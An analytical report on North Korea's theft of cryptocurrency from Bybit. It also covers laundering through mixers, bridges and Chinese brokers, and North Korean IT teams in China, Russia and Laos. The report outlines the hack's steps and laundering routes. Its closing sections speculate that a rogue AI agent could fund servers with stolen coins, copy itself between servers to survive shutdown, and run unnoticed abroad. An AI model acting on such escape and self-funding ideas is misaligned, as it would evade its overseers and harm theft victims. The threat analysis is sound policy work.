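To choose a target, the hackers had to know which exchanges held large sums, which companies supplied their wallets, and which employees at those companies had enough access. Much of this is public. Anyone can see a wallet's past transfers on the blockchain, including the January 14 transaction that resembled the forged one. The MSMT says that earlier in February, a TraderTraitor hacker examined the address the group later robbed and gathered information about Safe{Wallet}. This research takes a good understanding of the industry and a lot of reading. Other North Korean groups do similar research.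 Before Citrine Sleet stole $50 million from the cryptocurrency company Radiant Capital in October 2024, one of its hackers contacted a developer there while posing as a former contractor the developer trusted.

The deception took social skill and some programming, because the hackers had to sound like people a developer would deal with at work and send a project that looked worth opening. This kind of deception also takes a tolerance for failure. CryptoCore, TraderTraitor's sister group, contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in 2024. The MSMT names three companies that suffered major losses as a result, totaling about $25 million. Even if there were several more, most of those contacts must have failed.

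The hackers needed technical knowledge and restraint to move through Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account. When they couldn't register their own device, they found another way in, and then kept to the developer's working hours for nearly two weeks. Someone watching the account's logs closely might still have caught them, because their connections came through a commercial VPN from a computer identified as running Kali Linux, a system built for security testing, while the developer's laptop was a Mac. Mandiant has often seen TraderTraitor use this combination of a commercial VPN and Kali Linux.

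Altering the display was the most specialized task. The hackers had to understand how the website, the server and the wallet contract worked together, then make a change that would fool three people on a live site and leave other customers unaffected. The code was short, and their smart contract did little except overwrite one value. The hard part was knowing which value to overwrite and how to get people to authorize it. The hackers may have rehearsed on their own wallet, though this is an inference.

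The hackers needed Bybit to start a transfer from the cold wallet and couldn't force one, so they had to wait. The altered page acted only when a Bybit signer approved a transaction, and each day it stayed online gave someone another chance to notice it. By Elastic's dating, the wait lasted only two days. Past transfers on the blockchain may have given the hackers an idea of when the next top-up was due. The cleanup two minutes after the theft suggests that a person or a script was watching for the transfer.

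The attack was only partly sophisticated, though Safe{Wallet} called it "highly sophisticated", as hacking victims often do. The hackers combined a familiar trick and widely available tools with a small amount of expert work. Much of the rest was reading, writing messages and waiting, ordinary work that AI tools could take over if they are reliable enough.

### The response, and how little came back

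On February 26, five days after the theft, the FBI blamed North Korea. Its *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) listed about 50 Ethereum addresses linked to the thieves and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions from those addresses. It gave no evidence for the attribution, but an independent investigator known as ZachXBT had already connected the theft to Lazarus by tracing the coins, and Safe{Wallet}'s investigation with Mandiant also attributed it to TraderTraitor.

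Bybit first had to stay solvent. It took out a loan to cover the shortfall in its reserves and told customers they wouldn't lose money, but many withdrew their funds anyway. The MSMT puts these withdrawals at $4 million, which looks like a mistake, because the CoinDesk headline it cites says "over $4 billion".

Bybit also offered a bounty that let anyone who retrieved stolen funds keep 10 percent. The Block reported a further offer of 5 percent to exchanges and mixers (services that pool different people's coins to hide where they came from) that helped to freeze the funds. Finance Magnates' *Bybit offers 140m bounty as crypto industry rallies after historic hack* put the bounty at up to $140 million, which is 10 percent of $1.4 billion.

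Bybit recovered little of the stolen money. Within days, some Ethereum researchers estimated that it had recovered more than $100 million, which proved far too high. In March 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 77 percent of the stolen funds remained traceable, 20 percent had "gone dark" and 3 percent had been frozen. Traceable coins can be frozen or returned only if someone with control over them agrees. By August 2026, according to Bybit (2026), the company had recovered about $48.4 million, and exchanges and custodians were holding another $30.5 million or so. Together that is a little over 5 percent of what the hackers took.

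The MSMT says the thieves had converted all of the Bybit funds into ordinary money by September 2025. That can't be literally true if exchanges still held some of the coins the following August, so the MSMT presumably means only the coins the thieves still controlled.

In August 2026 Bybit announced that it had sued North Korea, the Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Lazarus Group in a federal court in Washington. The court found that Bybit was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction. North Korea is unlikely to pay any damages, but while the case continues, the injunction also bars the unidentified people who hold or move the stolen coins from transferring the assets Bybit has identified.

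## Turning stolen cryptocurrency into cash

The Bybit thieves took most of their haul in ether, which few sellers of fuel or machine tools accept. Lawfare's *The World’s Underground Bankers* calls stealing cryptocurrency "only half the challenge". The thieves also have to launder the coins, hiding where they came from, and then cash them out for ordinary money. Software already does much of the laundering, but cashing out still depends on people with bank accounts, most of them in China.

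### From theft to payout

Whether anyone can freeze stolen cryptocurrency depends on which coin it is and where it is held. An exchange can freeze coins in a customer's account because it holds the keys. A company that issues a *stablecoin*, a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, can often freeze it in anyone's wallet. Tether can do this with its stablecoin USDT. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in a private wallet.

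The MSMT describes a common laundering pattern of nine steps, though thieves skip some. Several steps repeat, so the nine serve six functions: swapping, mixing, moving between blockchains, storing, converting and paying out.

Thieves often start with a mixture of tokens, including some that an issuer could freeze. They quickly swap these on decentralized exchanges (programs that trade automatically on a blockchain), mainly for ether, bitcoin or DAI, a stablecoin that no single company controls. The tracing firm Elliptic described the same pattern after the Bybit theft, according to The Daily Hodl (2025). An issuer therefore has to freeze the tokens before the swap. After the Binance theft, issuers and others froze a large part of the haul, but TRM Labs found that everything the thieves still held was in assets without an issuer.

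Mixing makes the coins harder to recognize. An exchange that would freeze a deposit from an address linked to the Bybit theft may accept the same money after a mixer has pooled it with other people's. The thieves sometimes mix early, sometimes after changing the money into bitcoin, and sometimes at both points.

To move coins between blockchains, the thieves use *bridges*, which take in coins on one blockchain and pay out coins on another. Investigators then have to match the deposit with the payout before they can continue tracing. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, the thieves had turned about 86 percent of the ether stolen from Bybit into bitcoin within a month. Some of this conversion goes through individual traders with accounts at ordinary exchanges, which can freeze those accounts. The thieves also make heavy use of *aggregators*, programs that pick the cheapest or fastest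 route through many bridges and exchanges. The user often doesn't see which services the aggregator has picked, so stolen coins can pass through a service the thieves didn't choose.

The thieves can then leave bitcoin in a private wallet for as long as they like. 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026) cites a tracing firm's finding that in 2022 North Korea still held $170 million in unlaundered cryptocurrency, some of it stolen as early as 2017. Other thieves also leave stolen funds untouched. Global Ledger, which sells tracing software, found that about half of the $4.04 billion stolen in 255 hacks in 2025, by North Koreans and others, was still unspent.

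When the thieves want cash, they move the money to the Tron blockchain and convert it into USDT. This again exposes the money to being frozen by Tether or by any exchange where a broker has an account. The thieves probably accept the risk because brokers want a steady dollar value, though this is an inference. In a case that 38 North describes, a payment company in Singapore changed bitcoin into USDT for a corporate customer, then froze all of the customer's funds after learning that one of the customer's wallets had links to the Lazarus Group.

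The broker pays out in ordinary money, often into accounts with cards from UnionPay, the Chinese card network. The accounts are in Chinese citizens' names, but North Koreans control them. A bank could freeze such an account, but it would first have to notice that someone other than the account holder is using the card.

### The brokers

An over-the-counter broker can exchange cryptocurrency for cash without sending money across a border. Suppose a hacker sends a broker in China $100,000 in USDT. The broker keeps $5,000 as a fee and deposits yuan worth $95,000 in an account the hacker controls, using money that was already in China. The blockchain shows the USDT arriving and the bank's records show a domestic deposit, but neither record connects the two. The broker can later sell the USDT to someone who wants dollars abroad.

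The MSMT names several such brokers. It says that in 2017 Zhang Yujun laundered stolen bitcoin and deposited the proceeds at the Agricultural Bank of China, in an account that a hacker held under another person's name. Wu Huihui helped a hacker sell more than $2.6 million in bitcoin. Cheng Hung Man, who worked with Wu from Hong Kong, used front companies to get around banks' checks and reach the American financial system. Two employees of a technology company in Shenzhen also helped hackers obtain false identity documents and plan thefts.

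North Korea can bring the proceeds into the country as goods instead of money. According to 38 North, American prosecutors charged the North Korean banker Sim Hyon Sop in 2023 with conspiring with Wu, Cheng and a third trader. The network laundered the proceeds of hacks and paid US dollars for goods that North Korea was buying through front companies in Hong Kong.

Some intermediaries buy the stolen coins at a discount. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a paper for the British defense institute RUSI, describes how investigators try to spot the handover. One sign is that the coins begin to mix with the proceeds of "pig butchering", a fraud in which criminals befriend victims before selling them fake investments. Elliptic believes that the handover often happens on the Bitcoin blockchain. After the handover, North Korea has been paid, and the buyer bears the risk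 that someone will freeze the coins.

### Where the Bybit money went

North Korea stole more from Bybit than its usual helpers could handle. The MSMT says the hackers probably outsourced part of the laundering to Chinese intermediaries, as they had after earlier thefts, and brought in more of North Korea's own representatives abroad. The incident-response company ZeroShadow, which Owen and També interviewed, found a network of launderers and traders, many of them Chinese nationals, who worked around the clock to move the funds.

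The MSMT gives amounts for only two brokers. One, in Hong Kong, had helped cash out more than $100 million of the Bybit money by April 2025. The other, based in Russia, cashed out at least $60 million in cryptocurrency, only some of it from Bybit. A North Korean in Cambodia moved funds so they could be cashed out elsewhere, including in Hong Kong.

Even if all $160 million had come from Bybit, that would be only about 11 percent of the $1.46 billion stolen. The MSMT's conclusion that the thieves had probably cashed out everything by September 2025 therefore rests mostly on unpublished information from a member government. Sales at a discount could explain part of the gap, because North Korea may have received its money while buyers were still moving the coins.

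If the conclusion is roughly right, the network handled an average of at least $6 million a day for about seven months, excluding coins that Bybit recovered or exchanges froze. So the brokers could process the proceeds of a very large theft, but not quickly.

### Why the Munchables thieves gave the money back

Thieves without such preparation can end up with very little cash, as happened after a theft in March 2024. Munchables was an online game on Blast, a network built on top of Ethereum. One of its developers, probably a North Korean IT worker, could move the project's funds. On March 26, the developer and any accomplices used that access to take about 17,414 ether, worth $62.5 million, but they cashed out only $6,220, or about 0.01%.

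The ether was on Blast, and the thieves needed a bridge to move it to another network. Independent bridges were fast but accepted no more than 3 ether (about $10,800) at a time, because they pay out from a limited pool of coins on the destination network. Moving all the stolen ether this way would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own bridge had no size limit but made users wait 14 days for a withdrawal, which would have left the $62.5 million in public view and given the network's operators time to respond.

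The thieves started trying to move the coins within two minutes. The MSMT takes this as a sign that they were improvising, because they don't seem to have known about the limits. The next day, after talking to Blast's creator, they returned the money. The Block's *Munchables recovers $62 million taken in security breach* reported that the developer had agreed to give up the wallet's keys unconditionally. North Korea's role was unclear at the time, but the MSMT later said industry sources had confirmed it.

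A thief who robbed the trading platform PolyNetwork in 2021 also gave the coins back. Elliptic's Robinson told Fortune (2021) that the case showed how hard it was to launder and cash out stolen cryptocurrency when everyone could trace it. The Bybit theft suggests that traceability alone isn't enough to stop thieves from cashing out. Investigators followed most of those coins for weeks, but the thieves had brokers willing to handle them. The Bybit thieves also took more than 20 times as much as the Munchables thieves, so the size of the theft wasn't the main obstacle either.

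### Huione Group

Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Cambodia, gave criminals several of these services in one place. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), a rule from the US Treasury's financial crimes office, describes three main parts:

- Huione Pay exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money.
- Haowang Guarantee ran a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram where merchants sold money laundering and tools for online fraud.
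- Huione Crypto ran an exchange and issued a dollar stablecoin that the group advertised as impossible to freeze.

The marketplace had processed at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021, according to Chainalysis figures that FinCEN cites. American officials traced only about $37.6 million from North Korean thefts to the group, including part of the DMM Bitcoin haul. The true amount may be higher, but North Korea looks like a small customer of a business that depended mainly on fraud. Such a business can survive without North Korea, so North Korea can expect to find others like it. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* describes casinos and cryptocurrency exchanges in Cambodia, Myanmar, Thailand and Laos that have served the same purpose.

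Personal relationships mattered even in cashing out. Between 2022 and 2024, a North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau worked with Huione Pay officials to move cryptocurrency and ordinary money. The MSMT, citing FinCEN, says that the officials knew of the person's connection to North Korea and that at least one of them met with the person regularly, face to face.

FinCEN issued its rule in October 2025, and it took effect on November 17. The rule bars American banks from keeping Huione's *correspondent accounts*, which let a foreign institution make and receive payments through an American bank. Banks must also take steps to keep Huione from reaching them through another foreign bank's account. In announcing the rule, FinCEN called the group "a critical node" for laundering the proceeds of North Korean thefts. The rule makes it much harder for Huione to use dollars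 in the banking system, but it can't stop a transfer between two private wallets.

Other measures affected the group more directly. In July 2024 Tether froze USDT in a Huione wallet that had reportedly received about $35 million from the DMM Bitcoin theft. Telegram removed the marketplace in May 2025. Cambodia's central bank declined to renew Huione Pay's license and in December 2025 announced the company's liquidation. But FinCEN has since proposed extending its rule to the Cambodian company H-Pay Service and any other successor, which suggests the business has tried to continue under new names.

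### Buying and selling in stablecoins

North Korea can avoid brokers if the other side of a deal accepts cryptocurrency. The MSMT lists five deals in USDT and links one of them, a missile sale, to the 221 General Bureau, North Korea's main arms dealer.

| Date | Deal | Value | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Selling several tons of gold | About $300 million | An agent looked for a buyer |
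| 2024 | Paying for Russian fuel | Not known | A North Korean company tried to pay |
| Late 2024 | Selling portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan | Over $10 million | Officials had a contract |
| January 2025 | Selling military communications equipment to a customer in Laos | Not known | Sold, with part of the price in USDT |
| 2025 | Buying an armored vehicle | Nearly $1 million | An agent planned to pay in USDT |

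Only the sale in Laos had clearly gone through, so the list is better evidence of North Korea's intentions than of how much it trades this way. Such trade is attractive because a USDT payment can replace a trip to collect cash. In 2022, according to 38 North, an official from North Korea's embassy in Nigeria and another North Korean traveled to Niger and brought back hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash. 38 North expects North Korea to pay in cryptocurrency more often because cashing out is difficult.

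This method is limited because Tether can freeze the payment and cooperates with law enforcement in doing so. The seller also has to be willing to accept USDT, and a seller who needs to pay staff or taxes in ordinary money then has to find a broker. Selling gold or missiles for cryptocurrency doesn't solve the problem either, because North Korea still has to spend or convert the proceeds.

### Would the need for cash limit an agent?

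What follows is inference, because there is no public evidence that an autonomous agent has laundered money for North Korea.

Software is well suited to moving coins between blockchains. Aggregators already choose the routes, and Global Ledger found that the fastest thieves in 2025 first moved stolen funds two seconds after the theft. An AI agent could take over work that kept the launderers ZeroShadow described busy day and night, such as splitting sums, watching for freezes and switching routes when a service blocks an address. It would probably have checked Blast's transfer limits before the Munchables theft. It could also have made 5,800 small transfers without tiring, though it would still have had to wait for the bridges' pools to refill.

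The payout is harder to automate. After the Binance theft, the launderers made tens of thousands of transactions, but Elliptic said they would still need a service such as an over-the-counter broker to get cash, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). An agent can write to a broker, and the replies might also be automated. 38 North reports that a Russian in Argentina who converted stolen funds for North Koreans and other criminals apparently used a Telegram bot to exchange currencies. But police also seized $15 million in cash from this broker, and someone had to collect, store and hand over those banknotes.

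If North Korea adopted AI agents that stole twice as much cryptocurrency, its cash income wouldn't necessarily double. The brokers would have to find twice as much ordinary money and more bank accounts, and they might demand a larger discount. The extra coins could sit in private wallets for years. Stored bitcoin would still be worth its market price, but it couldn't pay for missile parts until someone accepted it.

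There is a good argument that none of this would restrain an agent acting for itself. An agent needs computing power, software and perhaps some human help rather than food or fuel, and it can find sellers of all three who take cryptocurrency. The North Korean hacking group Andariel does something similar when it uses ransom money directly for running costs such as rented servers, and Owen and També mention a case in which North Korea used cryptocurrency to recruit a South Korean official. People who accept such payments have to convert them to cash themselves, but the amounts are usually too small to need brokers as large as those who handled the Bybit money.

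An agent could also get by on much smaller sums. The Munchables thieves got out only $6,220 of the $62.5 million they stole, but that would rent a small server at $50 a month for more than ten years. A machine that can run a large AI model costs far more, so an agent that had to host its own model would need a steady income, though still far less than a missile program needs.

An agent paying its bills with stolen cryptocurrency would still have to launder it, because a hosting company might refuse money from an address on the FBI's list. It wouldn't have to launder cryptocurrency it had earned honestly. It would need a person with a bank account mainly to buy things that few people sell for cryptocurrency, such as a building lease or a power contract. Shutting down the brokers could therefore sharply reduce what North Korea gains from agents that steal for it, but would do little to stop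 a rogue agent that only has to pay for its server.

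## North Korean teams working from China, Russia, Laos and Cambodia

North Korea relies on other countries to house its IT workers and cash out their earnings. The MSMT estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers were abroad in early 2025, roughly four in five of them in China. UN resolutions had required every host country to send them home by the end of 2019.

### How many, and where

| Country | IT workers in early 2025 |
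|---|---|
| China | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| Russia | 150 to 300 |
| Laos | 20 to 40 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 5 to 15 |
| Guinea | 5 to 10 |
| Nigeria | Fewer than 10 |
| Tanzania | Fewer than 10 |
| Cambodia | Unknown |
| North Korea itself | 450 to 1,200 |

One member government thinks a few may be in Uganda too. The number of teams abroad has grown, but the number of countries hosting them has probably fallen. The MSMT attributes the decline to the 2019 deadline, the return of many workers during and after the pandemic, and North Korea's growing ability to do the work at home.

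Cambodia matters more for laundering than for IT work. Besides the officials who dealt with Huione, it hosted a representative of Saeng Pil Trading, an arms dealer under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The representative controlled accounts holding some of the more than $600 million stolen from the game Axie Infinity in March 2022.

In December 2026, *Laos serves as lesser-known hub for North Korea's illicit cyber operations* (Lee, 2026) still used these headcounts for Laos and for the total abroad. The MSMT's 2026 report has newer figures, but they cover all North Korean laborers abroad, including builders and factory hands. It estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 of them work in at least 17 countries, with 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. IT workers are therefore a small minority, but they bring in far more money per person. A laborer in Russia generates about $7,500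 a year in wages, and an IT worker who meets the usual quota brings in the same amount as 16 such laborers.

A much-quoted plan to send 40,000 North Koreans to Russia appears to include few IT workers. In early 2025, Russian companies in many industries had contracts for more than 40,000 North Koreans, but only 350 to 1,800 of the workers due that year might have been IT workers. The IT-worker contracts that the MSMT lists add up to about 400 posts, near the bottom of that range, including about 100 at an arts and humanities college in Moscow and about 140 at five companies in Vladivostok.

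Russia probably didn't receive all 40,000, because the MSMT's highest estimate for the end of 2025 is 30,000, including people who were already there. Most may not have done computer work. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) reports an MSMT estimate of up to 25,000 in the drone industry.

### A clothing factory in Dandong

Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company has 15 people in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. It belongs to a trading bureau affiliated with Office 39, which manages money for the leadership. Its staff there live in the dormitory of a clothing factory owned by a Chinese citizen of Korean ethnicity.

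They work in groups of four, mostly building gambling websites. One might write the program that tracks payments while another designs the pages. Kyonghung typically asks $5,000 to build a site and $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain it. Fifteen people would have to maintain 30 to 75 sites to meet the usual quota from maintenance fees alone, so they probably either earn less than the quota or rely on other income. They have also made money by selling account data taken from clients' databases and by helping criminal organizations' gambling sites rank higher in search results.

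Other teams in China do IT work that can help pay for weapons parts, and they also try to obtain the parts. Staff of Ryugyong Technology Company, which belongs to the department overseeing missile development, had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and tried to buy drone propellers, batteries and cameras in China or ship them through the country.

### From Dubai to Vladivostok and Vientiane

Chinyong, the IT company controlled by a bureau of the defense ministry, has moved its teams several times. Of two teams that used to work in Dubai, one is now in Vladivostok, Russia, under a front company called Alis, and the other went to Vientiane, Laos, behind a company whose name suggests it deals in real estate. Chinyong also has a team in Shenyang, China.

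Another Chinyong team, Umnal, left Laos and in late 2023 started work in Vladivostok, where it has a joint venture with Alis. Chinyong's representative in the city, Kim Sang Man, has helped pay workers in Vladivostok, Shenyang and Dubai, so the teams share at least some of their finances.

The United States sanctioned Alis in 2024, but the company kept operating. Treasury officials said in October 2026 that Kim Ki Hyok, a senior Alis employee, had sent at least $500,000 to North Korea since 2024 on behalf of a team in Russia (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Sanctions can make it harder for Alis to use banks, but only Russia can expel the company's staff.

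### Two teams that left Vientiane

The team that the MSMT calls Sangsin belongs to the academy that develops North Korea's missiles. Many of its members arrived in Laos in mid-2019, months before the UN deadline for sending North Korean workers home, and stayed about five years, during which the team earned over $2.5 million. In late 2024, some of its members moved to China. The MSMT says they were "almost certainly" on their way back to North Korea.

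A second team, Chonsurim, has at least eight workers. The North Korean who became a senior leader at an American start-up in 2022 belonged to it. Members come and go in stages, and the experienced ones teach newcomers programming and English before they leave, so the team can keep its skills and methods even when all its members change.

In August 2024 Chonsurim was working from an apartment complex in Vientiane. By April 2025 it was in Vang Vieng, a smaller town to the north. Such moves happened because Lao officials had the workers under surveillance in the capital, according to Greig (2026) in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*.

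Park Won-gon, a professor of North Korean studies, told Lee that Laos suits these teams because it has fairly lax regulation, good relations with Pyongyang and easy visas. Soo Kim, a former CIA analyst, suggested that North Korea may keep its teams there small on purpose, because small groups attract less attention and are easier to deny and cheaper to move.

### What a foreign base supplies

The MSMT thinks an IT worker in North Korea may earn about as much as one abroad. But workers abroad have more reliable internet and easier access to banks and facilitators. For example, a Vladivostok company that contracted for 25 workers agreed to open Russian bank accounts for them. A worker in Pyongyang would need somebody else's account and would lose access to the money if that person were arrested or backed out.

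Even so, North Korea is expanding its facilities in Pyongyang, the border city of Sinuiju and Rason, a trade zone in the northeast. In its assessment of the MSMT's findings, 38 North suggests that some of these may be used to train workers and coordinate teams abroad rather than to replace foreign bases.

It's unclear how much work has moved to North Korea. One member government estimated that 1,000 workers were in North Korea and 3,000 were abroad in 2021, which put a quarter at home. The midpoints of the ranges for early 2025 would put about 35 percent at home. But the number at home, 450 to 1,200, may not have risen, and the share could have grown because fewer people were abroad.

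By July 2025, North Korean IT workers were finding it hard to get into China. One North Korean company leased a building in Sinuiju where they could use Chinese internet without crossing the border. Another tried to get residency permits by passing its IT workers off as employees of a trading company. Other companies presented theirs as garment workers, a cover that would suit a team living at a clothing factory.

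Teams working from inside North Korea still depend on foreign companies for internet access. China Unicom, a Hong Kong internet provider and Russia's TransTeleKom have all worked on improving the country's connections. The workers in Sinuiju no longer need permission to enter China, but they still rely on it not to cut off their internet access.

### Managers and security officers

Team managers enforce quotas and obtain the workers' identity documents and payment accounts. A worker who left to freelance would have to replace much of what the job requires, which suggests that managers have a practical hold over their staff as well as an official one.

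The Ministry of State Security, North Korea's political police, reinforces ideology among workers abroad and tries to deter them from defecting. The MSMT says the ministry does this with some IT teams, but doesn't specify how many have an officer living with them. The ministry has also employed IT staff in Laos, where the workers it took over in 2023 were based.

Reports give more detail about construction workers. Global Rights Compliance, a legal organization in The Hague, found that North Korea chooses workers for Russia by how likely they are to obey. It prefers people with spouses, children or elderly parents at home, who would suffer if the worker disobeyed. Human Rights Watch (2026) summarizes the organization's interviews with 21 workers in three Russian cities. The workers said their passports were confiscated on arrival and they worked 12 to 16 hours a day, up to 364 days a year.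 The state typically took about $600 of their $800 monthly wage.

IT workers probably have more freedom in some respects, because they need the internet and have to talk to foreign clients. They may also be harder to watch, since a supervisor who doesn't know much programming can't easily tell whether a conversation with a client is about work. That may be one reason most of them have to record their screens. The threat to relatives would still work equally well on a programmer, since it doesn't depend on a supervisor noticing anything in time, but the regime can't use it on an AI agent.

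### What the host governments do

Security Council Resolution 2397 requires states to send home both North Korean workers and the officials who watch over them. It allows exceptions under national and international law, but not for IT workers as a group. A separate resolution forbids new work permits unless the Council's sanctions committee approves them. States must also expel anyone working for the Reconnaissance General Bureau. That presumably includes Kyonghung's director in Dandong, whom the MSMT describes as affiliated with the Bureau.

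In September 2026, North Korea called the MSMT's examination of its economic ties unlawful interference, Hou reported.

**China.** In 2024, a member of the MSMT gave China information about four groups of IT workers, including Chinyong's team in Shenyang. The MSMT says China "has not indicated that it took any action in response". Members also gave China the passport details, addresses and bank records of Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean bank official in Shenyang who had processed nearly $4 million in payments in late 2023. Yu was still doing business there in early 2025.

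China sent North Korean workers home in 2024, in groups of up to a few hundred that included IT workers. According to the MSMT's 2026 report, 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean laborers of all kinds returned home between 2023 and 2025. About 10,000 new laborers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the MSMT expects more. China seems to be managing the number of North Korean workers it hosts rather than trying to stop hosting them.

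China has been stricter with IT workers since one of them allegedly stole Chinese military secrets. Police arrested the worker in March 2025, according to the MSMT's first account, or in April, according to its second. China then increased its surveillance, and new teams had trouble getting in. This suggests that China will tolerate a team that defrauds foreign companies but not one that threatens China itself. But the arrest can't fully explain the stricter treatment, because the large repatriations had started earlier.

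Russia has done more than tolerate North Korean workers. The MSMT says the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise them. One educational organization sponsored visas for hundreds of workers in 2024, including IT workers from Saeng Pil, the arms dealer with a representative in Cambodia. *Overseas North Korean workers linked to Russia’s military supply chain* (Reddy, 2026) describes a newer investigation by Global Rights Compliance that documents a network of Russian companies and individuals disguising employment as education. A government that created such a scheme would presumably know what the workers are there to do.

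Western governments have responded with sanctions. In October 2026 the European Union sanctioned North Koreans and Russian entities in a package aimed mainly at Russia's arms industry (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). Later that month the United States sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). The Treasury accuses each of the Russians of laundering about $3.5 million for Amnokgang, the police ministry's IT company. Australia had announced its own sanctions the week before the United States did.

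In July 2026, Laos told the MSMT that 19 of the North Koreans named in the 2025 report had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and that all 19 had left by 2025. It denied that several of the named companies existed, and said it had set up a national committee to investigate the scheme and carry out the UN rules.

Even if this reply is accurate, teams could remain in Laos, because it covers only 19 named people. In March 2026 the United States sanctioned Yun Song Guk, who had led a different team in Boten, on the Chinese border. Laos has reasons to stay on good terms with both Koreas. It signed treaties on extradition and legal assistance with South Korea in December 2025, and its trade minister met a North Korean counterpart in Pyongyang in November 2026. Analysts told Lee that South Korea could use its economic ties to press for stronger enforcement, but doubted that its government was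 willing to.

Argentina and Pakistan are known for hosting facilitators rather than teams, and both have taken legal action. Argentina opened an investigation into the woman who ran Payoneer accounts for two workers, and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against Syeda Aliya Batool Zaidi, an alleged forger of identity documents, and began investigating two other people, according to Greig. Acting against a few local suspects is much easier for a government than confronting North Korea over thousands of workers.

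### Where North Korea might run its agents

Judging by where it places its workers, North Korea would probably run most of its autonomous agents abroad if it adopted them on a large scale. Agents would need reliable connections, rented servers and payment accounts, which are easier to get outside the country. An agent connecting directly from North Korea would also reveal a North Korean internet address, which exchanges and employers could block, so it would need at least a relay in another country, as the IT workers do.

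But agents are much easier to move than workers because they need no visas, beds or passports. When Lao officials began watching Chonsurim in Vientiane, it had to find new premises and move its people and equipment there. Someone can move an agent on a rented server by copying its files to another server, perhaps in a different country, and opening a new account. Authorities can deport an IT worker, but shutting down one copy of an agent achieves little if another is already running elsewhere.

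Agents might not need a tolerant government either. Lao officials could watch an apartment building, but would find it much harder to pick out one rented server among thousands used by ordinary customers. Laptop farms already let North Koreans operate computers in American homes, despite the FBI's efforts. An agent could similarly run in a country whose authorities would shut it down if they identified it.

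Hardware could limit this freedom to move. Eight programmers can carry their laptops across a border, but the machines needed to run many copies of a large AI model are heavy and expensive. If North Korea owned them, it would want to keep them somewhere no government was likely to seize them, such as Russia, perhaps China, or North Korea itself. If it rented them, it would avoid that problem, but the companies that own them could close its accounts.

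Friendly governments would therefore matter most for hosting expensive hardware and the people who supervise the agents. The agents could run in ordinary data centers in many countries, including hostile ones. Expelling a team from Vladivostok or Dandong might then disrupt supervision without stopping the agents.

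## The shortage of skilled hackers and what AI tools change

North Korea has enough programmers to fill thousands of ordinary remote jobs, but probably few people who could carry out something like the Bybit theft. TraderTraitor accounted for 91 percent of the cryptocurrency that the MSMT says North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025. The median TraderTraitor theft on the MSMT's list was worth about $40 million, compared with about $4.5 million for the other thefts. The regime may give TraderTraitor the best targets, but a gap that wide probably also reflects a shortage of skilled hackers.

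The shortage starts with a lack of access to computers. Martyn Williams, who edits the website North Korea Tech, explained in NBC News's *How North Korea recruits its army of young hackers* (2017) that hackers in many countries teach themselves. In North Korea, nobody has the internet at home and few people have a computer, so the state has to pick its hackers and train them.

If AI tools can do part of a skilled hacker's work, they should help North Korea more than a country full of self-taught programmers. This is an inference, but North Korean hackers and IT workers already use the tools heavily. So far, the best evidence that the tools help them comes from the less skilled hackers and workers.

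### How the state picks and trains its hackers

*Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026) describes a training path that can begin in primary school. The brightest students, aged 11 to 17, go to elite schools such as the Kumsong middle schools in Pyongyang. They then attend Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology or a college focused on cyber engineering. Some graduate with about ten years of training. In return, their families may get extra rations and permission to move to Pyongyang. The top university students learn advanced hacking, then join either the Reconnaissance General Bureau or an IT unit under the munitions department or defense ministry. Another route is Mirim College, which Kim Jong Il ordered to be set up in 1986 and which trains "cyber-warriors", according to Daily NK's *A look at Mirim College*.

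Such a system can't respond quickly to new demand. A child who entered it at 11 in 2017, when the hackers were turning from banks to cryptocurrency, would graduate in about 2027. Clifford and colleagues say the number of cyber operators doubled between 2013 and 2018, so the system can grow, but new graduates are not yet experienced at theft.

North Korea's best mathematics students are very good. Mic's *North Korean college coders beat Stanford University in a 2016 competition* reports that the country won 19 gold medals in 13 years at the International Mathematical Olympiad and never placed lower than 19th among more than 100 countries. But each country sends only six students, so we can't tell from the medals how many more North Korea has at that level.

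Political screening narrows the pool further. Before sending IT workers overseas, the state checks the political and social backgrounds of candidates and their families, and excludes anyone with relatives abroad. At the last stage, candidates pay bribes to get the destination they want. The MSMT says that Moranbong University, which has long supplied the Reconnaissance General Bureau's cyber units, often sends them graduates with elite connections. Inside the program, family and political ties can count as much as technical skill for promotion, according to CyberScoop's *North Korea's 'state-run syndicate' looks at cyber operations as a survival mechanism*.

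Even this vetting doesn't guarantee loyalty. According to *Being a North Korean Hacker Is About to Be Less Fun* (Uren, 2026), North Korea caught a group of former military intelligence operatives hacking into the country's own banks to enrich themselves in the summer of 2026. The regime needs people who are both skilled and trustworthy, so it has fewer to choose from than if it needed only one of those qualities.

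North Korea partly makes up for the shortage by training people on the job. Many early members of groups such as Lazarus have become managers who train new recruits, and staff move between hacking, freelance IT work and management as the regime's priorities change. New IT workers also get induction material that explains which websites to use and how to communicate, and that includes reference questions about software development. An AI chatbot is much more useful than this material because it can answer questions the material doesn't cover.

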